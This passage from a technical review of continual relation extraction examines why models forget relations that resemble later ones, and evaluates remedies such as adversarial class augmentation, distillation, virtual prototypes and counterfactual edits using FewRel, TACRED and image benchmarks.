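In most experiments, researchers randomly divide 80 FewRel relations into ten tasks of eight, or 40 TACRED relations into ten tasks of four, and a model learns the tasks in sequence. In each task, the model first trains only on the new relations, with 420 sentences for each in FewRel. It then replays a small memory that holds ten sentences for every relation so far, including the new ones. The researchers usually choose these by grouping a relation's sentences into ten clusters with similar representations and storing the sentence nearest the center of each. After every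 task, the model classifies test sentences from all the relations it has learned, without being told which task each sentence came from. The researchers repeat this with five random task orders and average the results.

Wang and colleagues, who devised the "child" and "father" example, tested EMAR and RP-CRE, two leading methods that use BERT. On FewRel, EMAR's accuracy fell from 98.1% after the first task to 83.6% after the tenth. Some of this fall is due to the harder task of choosing among 80 relations instead of eight, not to forgetting. A model trained on all 80 relations at once had an average F1 of about 90%, so more than half of EMAR's fall would probably have occurred even if all the data had been available throughout.

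### Measuring forgetting

To compare relations, Wang and colleagues use a *forgetting rate*. Suppose a model learns relation r in task i, and F_j is its F1 score on r after task j. The drop at task j is the gap between the best earlier score and the current one:

d_j = max(F_i, …, F_{j−1}) − F_j

The forgetting rate after k tasks is the average drop over all the tasks that followed the first lesson:

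FR_r = (d_{i+1} + … + d_k) / (k − i)

If a model learns the relation "child" in the first task and its F1 scores on it after four tasks are 95, 94, 80 and 82, the drops from the best earlier score are 1, 15 and 13. The last drop is 13 even though the score rose from 80 to 82, because the best earlier score is still 95. The forgetting rate is the average drop, (1 + 15 + 13)/3 = 9.7. An early fall raises this rate more than a late one. With scores of 95, 94, 94 and 80, the final score is lower, but the rate is only 5.7.

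A high forgetting rate doesn't prove that the model has lost anything. Suppose the test set has 140 "child" sentences and 140 newly added "father" sentences, and the model labels all 280 "child". It still gets every "child" sentence right, but only half of its "child" answers are correct, so its F1 for "child" falls from 100% to 67%. This drop counts as forgetting a third, even though the model recognizes "child" sentences as reliably as before.

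### Which relations suffer, and when

Wang and colleagues sorted FewRel's relations into thirds by their forgetting rate. These are the results for EMAR:

| Third of relations | Forgetting rate | Similarity to nearest relation | F1 after ten tasks | F1 with all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least forgotten | 1.3 | 0.42 | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Middle | 4.5 | 0.53 | 84.6% | 90.9% |
| Most forgotten | 9.4 | 0.62 | 69.8% | 81.5% |

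RP-CRE's results were almost the same, with a rate of 9.9 for the most forgotten third. On TACRED, the rates for that third were 13.7 and 15.3. (The similarities seem to be on a different scale from the cosines quoted earlier, so only their order is informative.)

The relations with the closest neighbors are therefore forgotten most. But they are also hard for the model trained on all the data at once, which scored 16 points lower on the most forgotten third of relations than on the least forgotten third. For EMAR, the gap was 26 points. About three fifths of these relations' disadvantage is therefore unrelated to the order in which the model learned them. Some of them may simply be hard to tell apart using only one sentence.

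Wang and colleagues ran both methods on 50 task orders and recorded each time a relation's F1 fell by more than 10 points after a single task. They then checked whether that task had introduced one of the relation's five most similar relations.

| Method and dataset | Sharp drops | With one of the five nearest relations arriving |
|---|---|---|
| EMAR, FewRel | 666 | 92% |
| RP-CRE, FewRel | 781 | 88% |
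| EMAR, TACRED | 766 | 90% |
| RP-CRE, TACRED | 949 | 81% |

These percentages need a baseline, because a task of eight relations will often include one of the five by luck. If eight of the 79 other relations arrive at random, the probability is

1 − (71 · 70 · 69 · 68 · 67) / (79 · 78 · 77 · 76 · 75) = 0.42

The corresponding figure for TACRED is about 44%. So the association is weaker than 92% suggests, but still strong. On FewRel, a sharp drop was roughly 10 to 16 times as likely in a task that introduced a close neighbor as in one that did not. For "mother", more than 90% of the sharp drops came in the task that introduced its nearest neighbor, "spouse", though a task would include "spouse" only about 10% of the time by chance.

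### The retrieval test

Wang and colleagues argue that a model often learns a relation badly from the start, because a task of eight randomly chosen relations rarely contains several similar ones. Most earlier research held that the model learns each relation well and that training on later tasks then damages what it learned.

To check this, they examined relations before later training could damage them. For each relation whose performance had dropped sharply, they trained a model on a single task containing that relation and seven others (three others for TACRED). They then ranked all the dataset's test sentences by similarity to the relation's prototype. For FewRel, they counted how many of the top 100 sentences expressed the relation. For TACRED, where some relations have few test sentences, they checked only as many top results as the relation had test sentences.

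| Third of relations | EMAR, FewRel | All data at once, FewRel | EMAR, TACRED | All data at once, TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least forgotten | 95.6% | 99.7% | 69.8% | 94.0% |
| Middle | 73.9% | 95.6% | 46.1% | 84.2% |
| Most forgotten | 49.3% | 86.8% | 30.1% | 68.9% |

For the most forgotten relations in FewRel, about half of the sentences that EMAR ranked as most similar right after learning a relation expressed a different one. RP-CRE's results were within seven points of EMAR's. In a separate case, a plot of EMAR's representations after it had learned "mother" but not yet "spouse" showed sentences for the two relations mixed together. When "spouse" arrived, the F1 for "mother" fell by 14 points.

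The comparison with the last model doesn't isolate the effect of labels for the similar relations, which is what Wang and colleagues care about. That model was trained on those labels, but also on ten times as many relations and sentences. A fairer comparison would train two models on tasks of equal size, only one of which includes a relation similar to the one being studied.

The choice of the other seven relations may also have exaggerated the problem. Wang and colleagues drew them from relations that had not suffered sharp drops, and such relations tend to lack close neighbors. In the ordinary setup, a relation shares its first task with at least one of its five nearest neighbors about 38% of the time. The test therefore probably shows what happens after an unusually easy first task.

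It also doesn't identify the shortcut, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They report how many retrieved sentences were wrong but not which relations those sentences expressed. Brody and colleagues did list the wrong sentences in their similar ranking test, and the wrong sentences for "mother" all came from "spouse" and "child". That makes entity types a likely shortcut here too, but EMAR could have relied on something else that related sentences share, such as mentions of a family or a wedding.

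### Poor learning or later damage?

The link between forgetting and similarity, the timing of the sharp drops and the larger gap between EMAR and the model with all the data fit both explanations. If the model learned "mother" by checking for two people, that check fails once "spouse" arrives, since "spouse" also involves two people. But later training should also do the most damage to similar relations. During the first stage of a new task, the model trains only on new sentences, and each one lowers the score of every old relation in proportion to the probability the model gives that relation. A "spouse" sentence that looks like "mother" therefore lowers the score for "mother" much more than the score for "architect".

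The retrieval test helps to settle the question, because no later training could have caused the failure. Experiments that test for damage directly provide more evidence. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) trained Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 80 FewRel relations in eight tasks without replaying any old examples. Its accuracy at the end was 13%. They then trained a linear probe on its frozen representations, using sentences from all 80 relations. The probe reached 77%, compared with 52% for one trained on the model's representations from before it had learned any of the tasks.

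So the model's representations had become more useful over the eight tasks, even though its original classifier now barely worked. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) similarly found in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* that BERT kept good representations for old text-classification and question-answering tasks with very little or no replay. This is strong evidence that later training does not destroy the representations, and it agrees with the research on image networks described earlier.

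Later training can also damage the classifier. In a related experiment on sorting users' requests by intent, Zheng and colleagues found that the weights for old classes had moved away from the directions that suited those classes. To prevent such changes, they froze the encoder after a short period of training on the first task, and froze each relation's weights once the model had learned that relation. With a classifier that ignored the size of the weights, accuracy on FewRel rose to 46%. It reached 62% when they also created the outputs for all future relations at the start. Much of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from damage to the classifier, at least without replay.

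Yet 62% is 15 points below the probe's 77%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen weights, which cannot improve when new relations arrive. Lesort's frozen networks failed for much the same reason.

The 77% result also affects how to interpret the retrieval test. A ranking by overall similarity can miss weaker cues, as can the nearest-neighbor test described earlier. "Badly learned" may therefore mean that the model gave too little weight to the words that distinguish a mother from a wife, rather than that it had no information about them. However, Zheng and colleagues used a different model and did not separately report the probe's accuracy on similar relations.

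### Ten old sentences against hundreds of new ones

A third, simpler explanation concerns training after the similar relation arrives. It comes from *Less is More* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022), published the same year by the group that devised the retrieval test. The paper attributes much of the forgetting to the imbalance between hundreds of new sentences and ten stored ones per old relation. A classifier trained on both together learns to favor the new relations.

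One experiment compared two versions of the second training stage after an identical first stage. The balanced version used ten sentences for every relation, while the unbalanced version combined the stored sentences with all of the new data. Final accuracy on FewRel was 84.3% with balanced data and 75.8% with unbalanced data. With unbalanced data, the model assigned about 22% of all test sentences to a relation it had learned later than the correct one. Balancing cut this to 10% but raised mistakes in the opposite direction from 1.5% to 4.5%.

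Most of the mistaken answers in favor of later relations involved similar relations. For example, the models often took "location" for "headquarters location":

| Training | "Location" sentences labeled "headquarters location" |
|---|---|
| New sentences, then an unbalanced mixture | 52.1% |
| Unbalanced mixture, then balanced memory | 37.3% |
| New sentences, then balanced memory | 21.1% |
| All data at once | 7.8% |

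A different second stage cut the error rate from 52.1% to 21.1%, so poor initial learning can't be the whole explanation. Poor initial learning and the size of the memory could still each account for some of the remaining gap between 21.1% and 7.8%, since ten sentences may not be enough to learn how a location differs from a headquarters.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. When "spouse" arrived, a model that had learned "mother" thoroughly would need little from its ten stored sentences, while one that had learned only to detect two people would have to learn the difference between the two relations from those ten. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason EMAR lost so much on "mother", and they therefore add artificial similar classes to the first stage of training.

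*Enhancing Continual Relation Extraction via Classifier Decomposition* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce both problems during that stage. Its method saves a copy of the old relations' weights before each new task and restores it before replay, which undoes any damage to the classifier. It also slows updates to the old weights while the model learns the new relations. If a "father" sentence scores high for "mother", training can reduce the loss either by weakening the "mother" weights or by giving the sentence a more distinctive representation. Slowing updates to the "mother" weights encourages the model to learn the more distinctive representation.

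Together, the two measures raised final accuracy from 83.5% to 84.6% on FewRel and from 77.6% to 78.6% on TACRED. Slower updates contributed slightly more than restoring the weights. The gains are small, perhaps because replay already repairs much of the classifier. FewRel accuracy is still about five points below that of a model trained on all the data at once.

### The same pattern in other models

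Zhao, Cui and Hu (2023), in *Improving Continual Relation Extraction by Distinguishing Analogous Semantics*, found the same pattern in two other methods, CRL and CRECL. The researchers grouped relations by how similar each was to its nearest neighbor, then measured how far accuracy on each relation fell between its first task and the end. The table shows the results on FewRel.

| Similarity to nearest relation | CRL: final accuracy | CRL: drop | CRECL: final accuracy | CRECL: drop |
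|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 71.1% | 9.7 | 60.4% | 18.9 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 78.8% | 5.7 | 78.4% | 6.8 |
| Below 0.70 | 87.9% | 3.2 | 83.0% | 5.1 |

In one case, accuracy on "location" fell from 98% to 60% after the model learned "country of origin". Zhao and colleagues also found that, with CRL on FewRel, when accuracy on a relation fell by at least 40 points from one task to the next, its highest similarity to any other relation rose from 0.784 to 0.944 on average. When the drop was below 20 points, that similarity stayed at 0.715. Accuracy here is measured on the old relation's own sentences, which avoids the problem with F1 described above, so the drops mean that the models were assigning those sentences to other relations.

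Zhao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the forgetting to the decay of knowledge about similar relations, which is closer to the traditional view. They did not run an equivalent of the retrieval test, and their results fit either explanation.

Their remedy works mostly during replay. It expands the memory to four times its size by swapping entities between stored sentences of the same relation and by attaching unrelated sentences. It also trains the model to place each sentence closer to its own relation's prototype than to the most similar wrong one, which makes that relation a hard negative. Finally, it uses *distillation*, which trains the updated model to reproduce the probabilities that its previous version gave to the old relations. The weight on each combination of a sentence x and an old relation r is

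w = s(x, r) · (1 − p)^γ

where s is larger when x resembles r's prototype. The factor (1 − p)^γ, which HCRP also uses, gives more weight to sentences whose correct relation has a low probability p.

The effect on similar relations was modest. Zhao and colleagues selected relations from the first five tasks that had a close neighbor in a later task:

| Method | FewRel accuracy | FewRel drop | TACRED accuracy | TACRED drop |
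|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRECL | 66.0% | 23.6 | 62.3% | 25.3 |
| CRL | 69.7% | 19.0 | 68.9% | 20.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 71.1% | 18.7 | 70.4% | 18.3 |

On FewRel, the new method reduced the drop by only 0.3 points compared with CRL. Removing the weighted distillation lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points on FewRel and 0.9 on TACRED. Such limited gains would make sense if the problem began in the initial learning, because distillation preserves the previous model's predictions, including any that depend on a shortcut, and swapping entities within a relation usually leaves their types unchanged.

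### Continual learning with large language models

Later methods give models more explicit information about how similar relations differ. In *Rationale-Enhanced Language Models are Better Continual Relation Learners*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain why each training sentence expressed its relation, then trained a smaller model, T5, to produce the relation and the explanation. Before replay, GPT-3.5 wrote new explanations for the stored sentences that ruled out similar relations. For example, it explained why the relation between *Predator 2* and *Predators* is "followed by" rather than "follows".

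Xiong and colleagues report large F1 gains on similar relations, mostly from the original explanations. Final accuracy was 80.8% on TACRED and 85.1% on FewRel. Without the contrasting explanations, it was only 0.6 and 0.3 points lower, respectively.

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Wisdom from Errors*, fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Before each task, they tested the model on the new training sentences. For each sentence it got wrong, they built a longer prompt containing three examples of the most similar old relation, a sentence explaining how the two relations differ, and three earlier mistakes with similar causes. They then trained the model on both these prompts and ordinary ones.

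This raised final accuracy to 82.6% on TACRED and 89.0% on FewRel. The FewRel result is close to the roughly 90% that Wang and colleagues' model reached when trained on all the data at once, although Llama 3 would presumably score higher than BERT if trained that way.

Most of the improvement over earlier methods may come from the larger model. With ordinary prompts alone, Llama 3 scored 81.7% on TACRED, slightly above the best earlier method in the comparison. Accuracy was 81.9% when the prompts included similar examples without the sentence explaining the difference, and 82.5% when they included neither the similar examples nor the earlier mistakes. Similar examples may mislead the model unless the prompt explains the difference, but these gaps in accuracy are no larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the full method).

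Efeoglu, Paschke and Schimmler (2025) report much higher scores in *Post-Training Language Models for Continual Relation Extraction*, but on what appears to be an easier test. They fine-tuned three language models with replay. On TACRED, Mistral 7B finished at 96.9% and the much smaller Flan-T5 at 95.8%. However, the prompts list only the relations from the sentence's own task. If the test prompts do the same, the model chooses among four relations rather than 40 and never has to choose between relations from different tasks. Flan-T5's accuracy was 96.0% after the first task and barely changed over the next nine, as one would expect if the number of choices stayed the same.

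Language models can also answer with a relation that doesn't exist, an error an ordinary classifier can't make. Llama 2, the third model, finished at only 70.6%, mainly because it invented labels such as "columnist". Its accuracy on earlier tasks improved as training continued, apparently because it invented fewer labels. Efeoglu and colleagues count this improvement as positive transfer from later tasks to earlier ones, but it may reflect practice with the answer format more than better knowledge of the relations.

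Models still forget a substantial amount when each new relation comes with only a few training sentences. *Few-Shot, No Problem* (2025) adds written descriptions of the relations and tests both BERT and an encoder derived from a large language model. Even with these descriptions, the method's accuracy fell by 16.6% on FewRel and 10.0% on TACRED.

None of these 2025 studies reports how much of the remaining error comes from similar relations, so it is unclear whether similar relations are still the main problem. They still cause some errors. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, Llama 3 failed to recognize "city of birth", and the most similar relation it had already learned was "state or province of birth". Grouping a newer model's errors by similarity, as Zhao and colleagues did for CRL and CRECL, would show how common such cases are.

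## Making hard negative classes from the training data

A model that learns "mother" in a task with no other person–person relation can rely mostly on the entity types. Brody and colleagues eased a similar problem by adding labeled sentences for other relations, but in continual learning those sentences may not be available yet. Wang and colleagues' method, *adversarial class augmentation*, instead makes substitutes from the existing training sentences. It changes only the first stage of each task, in which the model trains on the new relations before it replays old ones.

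### From eight relations to twenty classes

When a task brings N new relations, the method has four steps:

1. For each relation whose meaning depends on the order of its entities, swap the head and tail in every sentence and give the results a new label. This makes a *reversed class*.
2. Pair the relations at random. For each pair, take a piece of a sentence from one relation that contains its head but not its tail, and a piece from the other that contains its tail but not its head. Join the two pieces and give the results a new label. This makes a *hybrid class*.
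3. Train the model to tell all the real and made-up classes apart.
4. Delete the outputs for the made-up classes and continue with replay as usual.

This gives at most N reversed classes and N/2 hybrid classes, rounded down. A FewRel task with eight new relations grows to 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 classes, and a TACRED task with four grows to 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The total is lower if some relations are symmetric, such as "spouse" and "sibling". Swapping the entities in a "spouse" sentence produces another correct "spouse" sentence, so treating it as a different class would create false negatives.

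Suppose one task contains these two sentences:

- "Anna's mother, Ruth, taught the piano." The head is Anna, the tail is Ruth, and the relation is "mother".
- "The library was designed by Maria Lopez." The head is the library, the tail is Maria Lopez, and the relation is "architect".

The method could turn them into the following examples:

| Made-up class | Sentence | Head | Tail | Cue that identifies it |
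|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed "mother" | Anna's mother, Ruth, taught the piano. | Ruth | Anna | Which person is the mother |
| Reversed "architect" | The library was designed by Maria Lopez. | Maria Lopez | The library | The order of the entity types |
| Hybrid of "architect" and "mother" | The library was designed by mother, Ruth, taught the piano. | The library | Ruth | Broken grammar |

Adding a reversed "mother" class raises the loss in the same way as adding "father" to "child" did in the earlier numerical example. A model that relies only on entity types gives both versions of "mother" equally high scores for any pair of people, so it can lower the loss by learning something else. Deleting the extra outputs later doesn't undo the changes they caused in the encoder.

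### Which shortcuts the made-up classes block

A made-up class is a hard negative only if it shares the cue that the model would otherwise rely on. Reversing the "mother" relation creates a hard negative because both versions connect two people, so the model has to identify which one is the mother. Reversing "architect" doesn't, because the original relation runs from a building to a person and the reversed one from a person to a building. A model can still classify every sentence correctly by checking the order of the entity types.

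Using reversed "mother" sentences as negatives still leaves other shortcuts open. The tail is always a woman in a real "mother" sentence, while in a reversed one it is the child. If half of the children are girls, a model that guesses only from the gender of the two names gets 75% of these sentences right. It would also accept any "spouse" sentence with a husband as the head and a wife as the tail. Learning the word "mother" and its place in the sentence would work better, and the 25% error rate puts some pressure on the model to do so during training.

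Reversing some relations produces exactly the class that the model will learn later. A reversed "child" sentence states who someone's parent is, so it is a correct example of "mother" or "father". Wang and colleagues introduce the problem with such a pair, in which "father" arrives two tasks after "child". Reversing "follows" likewise produces "followed by".

But if "follows" and "followed by" are in the same task, the model has to separate real "followed by" sentences from reversed "follows" sentences that mean the same thing. When 80 relations are randomly divided into tasks of eight, this happens about 9% of the time (7/79). Wang and colleagues don't describe any step that catches such pairs.

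Symmetric relations such as "spouse" get no reversed class. A model that learns "spouse" before "mother" therefore gets less help than one that learns "mother" first, although it may still benefit from a hybrid class.

A hybrid takes its head type from one relation and its tail type from the other. The hybrid in the table connects a building and a person, just like "architect", and contains the word "designed". It could therefore penalize a model that relies on the event-plus-type rule, but the model can also reject the sentence as ungrammatical. A hybrid of "constellation" and "mother" would be even easier to reject, since no real relation in the task is likely to connect a star and a person.

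Occasionally the pieces form a grammatical sentence. If the head comes from the "mother" sentence and the tail from the "architect" sentence, the result could be "Anna's mother was designed by Maria Lopez". This connects two people and contains the word "mother", but Maria Lopez is not Anna's mother. It is a much better hard negative, although a model could still learn to detect absurd sentences instead of checking who is related to whom.

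### Gains on FewRel and TACRED

Wang and colleagues added the method to EMAR and RP-CRE, the two continual-learning methods they had tested for forgetting. The table shows accuracy after ten tasks, averaged over five task orders.

| Method | FewRel | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| RP-CRE | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| RP-CRE with both kinds of made-up class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| EMAR | 83.6% | 76.1% |
| EMAR with hybrid classes | 83.9% | 76.8% |
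| EMAR with reversed classes | 84.3% | 77.4% |
| EMAR with both | 84.7% | 78.1% |

The full method raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.1 points on FewRel and by 0.9 to 2.0 on TACRED. Reversed classes contributed about twice as much as hybrids, and the combined gain was roughly the sum of the two. Wang and colleagues think reversed classes work better because their sentences stay fluent. But there are also usually twice as many reversed classes as hybrids, so the comparison doesn't show that one reversed class is more useful than one hybrid.

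The gain on FewRel shrank as the model had more old sentences to replay, from 2.8 points with five stored sentences per relation to 1.1 with ten and 0.7 with twenty. This makes sense if the made-up classes improve the initial learning, which matters more when the model has few old sentences to correct poor initial learning later.

With the made-up classes, EMAR's F1 score for the relation "mother" fell by only 4 points when "spouse" was added, instead of 14. A plot of the representations also showed the two relations more clearly separated before the model had trained on "spouse".

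### Little change for the most similar relations

"Mother" is a favorable case, because reversing it leaves the types unchanged. When Wang and colleagues divided all of FewRel's relations into thirds by their similarity to their nearest neighbor, the gains were much smaller:

| Third of relations | EMAR's F1 | With made-up classes | With all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 91.2% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
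| Middle | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Most similar | 75.3% | 76.2% | 84.0% |

The most similar third of the relations gained 0.9 points, closing about a tenth of the gap to the model trained on all the data at once. Their forgetting rate fell only from 7.5 to 7.1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model still catastrophically forgets these relations.

They also conclude that the method mainly helps the most similar relations, but this depends on an inconsistent entry in their table. The table lists the middle third's gain as 0.5 points, although the scores differ by 1.5. If the scores are right, the middle third gained most. A gain of 1.5 would also fit better with the overall improvement of 1.1 points, since the three gains would average 0.9 instead of 0.5.

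The retrieval test, which ranks sentences by their similarity to a newly learned relation, supports the same conclusion. On TACRED, the made-up classes raised precision from 69.8% to 77.9% for the least forgotten third of relations, but only from 30.1% to 33.5% for the most forgotten third. The representations therefore improved overall, but least for the relations the model forgot most.

This may be because reversing a relation imitates only some of its close neighbors. Reversing "father" gives a relation much like "child", but reversing "director" doesn't give one like "screenwriter", and reversing "publisher" doesn't give one like "developer". "Director" and "screenwriter" both link a film to a person, while reversed "director" links a person to a film. The model can therefore reject the reversed class by its entity types, without learning the difference between directing a film and writing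 one.

Other researchers' results also suggest that the overall benefit is modest. Zhao and colleagues ran the published code for EMAR with made-up classes and got 84.1% on FewRel, 0.6 points below the original result, and 78.4% on TACRED. When they added the made-up classes to their own method, its accuracy on FewRel fell from 84.2% to 83.9%. They attribute this drop to overlap, since their method already tries to separate similar relations.

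Xia and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding hard negative classes to their own method, which slows updates to old relations' weights. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 84.8% on FewRel and stayed at 78.6% on TACRED. In their experiments, plain EMAR scored 76.8% on TACRED, 0.7 points more than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Differences between implementations can therefore be a sizable fraction of the gains.

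Newer methods that don't use made-up classes have since outperformed this one. In a 2025 comparison by Yin and colleagues, a method that stores no old sentences scored 85.5% on FewRel and 81.5% on TACRED, and their own larger language model raised the scores further.

None of these experiments compared hard made-up classes with easy ones. One could test this with two versions of the training data, one reversing only relations whose two entities have the same type and the other reversing an equal number of the remaining relations. If both versions helped equally, the benefit would come from having more classes rather than from blocking the shortcut.

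### Classes made by mixing images

Image researchers had already tried adding temporary classes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning via Dual Augmentation*, blend two images from different classes:

x_new = λ·x_a + (1 − λ)·x_b

They draw λ at random between 0.4 and 0.6, so both images remain visible, and label the result as a new class. A task with ten classes has 10 · 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, so the network learns 45 extra classes along with the ten real ones. As in the method for relations, they remove the extra outputs at the end of the task.

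This differs from *Mixup*, a common technique that also blends images but adds no new classes. Mixup labels a blend of a cat and a dog as part of each, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Mixup lowered the final accuracy.

Their complete method stores no old images. Instead, it keeps the average representation μ_k of each old class k and a matrix V_k that describes how the class's representations vary around that average. The loss for each task has three parts:

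L = L_new + 10·L_old + 10·L_distill

L_new is the usual classification loss on the new data, including the mixed classes. L_distill penalizes changes in how the encoder represents the current images. L_old protects the old classes and averages the following value over all of them:

−log [ exp(s_k) / Σ_c exp(s_c + (w_c − w_k)ᵀ V_k (w_c − w_k)) ]

The scores s are those the classifier gives to μ_k, and w_c is the weight vector of class c. The added term is zero for class k itself. For another class, it is large if the representations of class k vary widely in the direction that separates the two classes. The classifier must then give the two classes more widely separated scores to keep the loss low. This approximates training on an unlimited number of artificial representations of each old class, without generating any.

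They tested the parts on CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first task and five in each of the next ten. For each old class, the baseline replayed only the class's average representation.

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.7% |
| With mixed classes | 41.6% |
| With the variation of old classes | 42.1% |
| With both | 45.1% |

Mixed classes thus added 6.9 points on their own and 3.0 on top of the other component. These gains are larger than those for relation extraction, but the settings are very different. The image networks started from random weights instead of a pretrained model like BERT, had no stored images to replay, and had much more room to improve.

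Zhu and colleagues designed the mixed classes to make the network learn more varied features useful for later classes, not to serve as hard negatives. To find out which features survive, they trained a network on 50 classes, then on 50 others, and compared its representations of the first 50 before and after the second round of training. The directions in which the representations varied most had changed least. Training with mixed classes increased the variation and spread it over more directions, while Mixup reduced it in the directions where it was greatest.

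A mixed image shares features with both of its source classes, but a network may still be able to tell all three classes apart using only the features it already relies on. Suppose it recognizes cats by a single cue that has a strength of 1 in cat pictures and 0 in dog pictures. In an even blend, the cue's strength might be about 1/2, so the network could separate the three classes by that strength without learning anything else about cats. It might also recognize blends by their faint, overlapping outlines, much as a language model can recognize hybrid text by its broken grammar.

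A real hard negative for "cat" would be something like a lynx, which has most of the same features at full strength. Mixed classes are therefore better described as a source of variety than as hard negatives, and measurements of the representations support this.

Variety can also help a network recognize that an image belongs to none of its classes. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they were less confident on images from four other datasets. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The average AUROC was 88.6% with ordinary training, 89.9% with Mixup, and 94.3% with mixed classes. But two of the four datasets contain handwritten digits and clothing, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so the average is weak evidence of how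 well the networks recognize unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones.

### Reserving space for classes that have not arrived

*Forward Compatible Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) prepares a network for future classes by adding *virtual prototypes*, trainable vectors that stand for classes with no images. The network first learns many classes from plentiful data. It then receives new classes with only five images each and represents each class by the average of those images, without changing the encoder. The initial training therefore has to leave room for the new classes.

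Their loss has four terms. In the formula below, ℓ(a, b) is the usual classification loss when the input is a and the target class is b:

L = ℓ(x, y) + γ·ℓ(x without y, v) + ℓ(z, v′) + γ·ℓ(z without v′, y′)

The first term is ordinary training on an image x of class y. The second term masks the score for y and uses v, the virtual class with the highest score, as the target. For a picture of a sparrow, the model should rank "sparrow" first and a virtual class second, ahead of every other real bird. This groups each real class more tightly and keeps the other classes away from the reserved region.

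The last two terms do the reverse for z, a blend of the network's internal representations of two images from different classes. The network should score z highest for its nearest virtual class, v′, and second highest for its nearest real class, y′. The fourth term keeps the virtual classes from squeezing the real ones too much. Zhou and colleagues recommend a value of 0.01 for γ, so the second-ranked classes have only a small influence.

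The method keeps the virtual prototypes after training. Classification takes into account how close an image is to each virtual prototype and how close that prototype is to each real class. By default, the number of virtual prototypes equals the number of classes still to come, which a deployed system wouldn't know. However, accuracy did not depend much on this number, and on CIFAR-100 it barely improved beyond 40 prototypes.

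On a dataset of 200 bird species, the network first learned 100 species, then ten more in each of ten rounds. Its final accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier method, although both had started at about 75.9%. Many bird species look alike, so this test is closer to the problem of analogous classes than one with cats and trucks. But Zhou and colleagues report only overall accuracy, with no separate figure for new species that closely resemble an old one.

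Virtual prototypes don't supply hard negatives in the sense used here. A prototype reserves a region of the representation, but it includes no picture of a finch that would force the network to learn how finches differ from sparrows. If the network represents both birds by the same few features, the finch will land among the sparrows instead of in the reserved region. The blended representations provide more training signal, but they are made from birds already in the training data.

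The two image methods also have opposite aims. Zhou and colleagues try to make each known class more compact, while Zhu and colleagues want less compact representations because features that seem useless now may be needed to recognize later classes. The argument about easy contrasts supports the second aim, at least when a new class differs from an old one in a detail the network might otherwise discard. Compactness may be more useful in Zhou and colleagues' setting because the encoder never changes after the initial training, so the old classes need to leave room for new ones.

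### Later methods

Researchers have continued to create extra classes in other ways. *Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning by Random Auxiliary Classes Augmentation and Mixed Features* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) creates them by choosing at random among three ways of altering an image. *PASS++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses transformed images to train more general features.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward and Backward Compatible Framework for Few-shot Class-incremental Pill Recognition*, applied virtual classes to a problem where the real classes already look alike. Their dataset has 600 images of each of 100 kinds of pill, collected from seven hospitals, and many of the pills are white and round. They combined virtual classes with a loss that groups images of the same kind of pill and separates different kinds, and their system outperformed existing methods.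 The network learns 60 kinds of pill at once before any new ones arrive, so the real data probably contains hard negatives that a random task of eight relations often lacks.

Other methods seek the same variety without inventing classes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Forward Compatibility in Class Incremental Learning by Increasing Representation Rank*, measure how many directions a representation uses with its *effective rank*:

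effective rank = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

where λ_i is the share of the total variation in direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is only about 1.2. Kim and colleagues found that the effective rank rose when they trained a network on more classes, which may be part of the reason that made-up classes help. They then rewarded a high effective rank directly during the first task. Adding this reward to eleven existing methods improved the average accuracy of every one.

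This is good evidence that variety can help without hard negatives. But variety doesn't guarantee that the network learns the feature it will need, because a representation can use many directions and still not distinguish a director from a screenwriter.

*InfoCL* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the adversarial class augmentation paper, takes a similar approach to text classification. It describes the earlier method as heuristic and limited to relation extraction, since other text-classification tasks have no head and tail entities to swap. The paper estimates how much information about the input remained in a model's representations after the first FewRel task. Three existing continual-learning methods scored between 2.08 and 2.20, while a model trained on all the relations at once scored 2.42. Models trained on small tasks had apparently discarded more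 of the information in the sentences.

InfoCL counters this by keeping a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each update, each weight in the copy is set to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the main model's value. The main model learns to match the copy's representations of sentences from the same class, because representations from earlier in training tend to retain more information. This raised the information score to 2.32. InfoCL's final accuracy on FewRel was 85.4%, compared with 84.7% for adversarial class augmentation. On TACRED, the two were practically equal at 78.2% and 78.1%.

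On the 16 FewRel relations most prone to confusion, InfoCL's final accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 75.3% for the better of two other methods. InfoCL's accuracy on these relations still fell by 11.8 points after the model first learned them, compared with 13.3 points for that other method. Song and colleagues did not include adversarial class augmentation in this comparison, so it is unclear whether made-up negatives or richer representations help more with these relations.

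## Changing the cue in existing examples

Reversing a "director" sentence doesn't show a model how directing a film differs from writing one, but replacing "directed" with "written" does. The entity types stay the same and the relation changes. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds edited copies like this to the training data. An edit can change the label and keep the suspected cue, or change the cue and keep the label. Suppose a model recognizes "architect" by checking for a building and a person:

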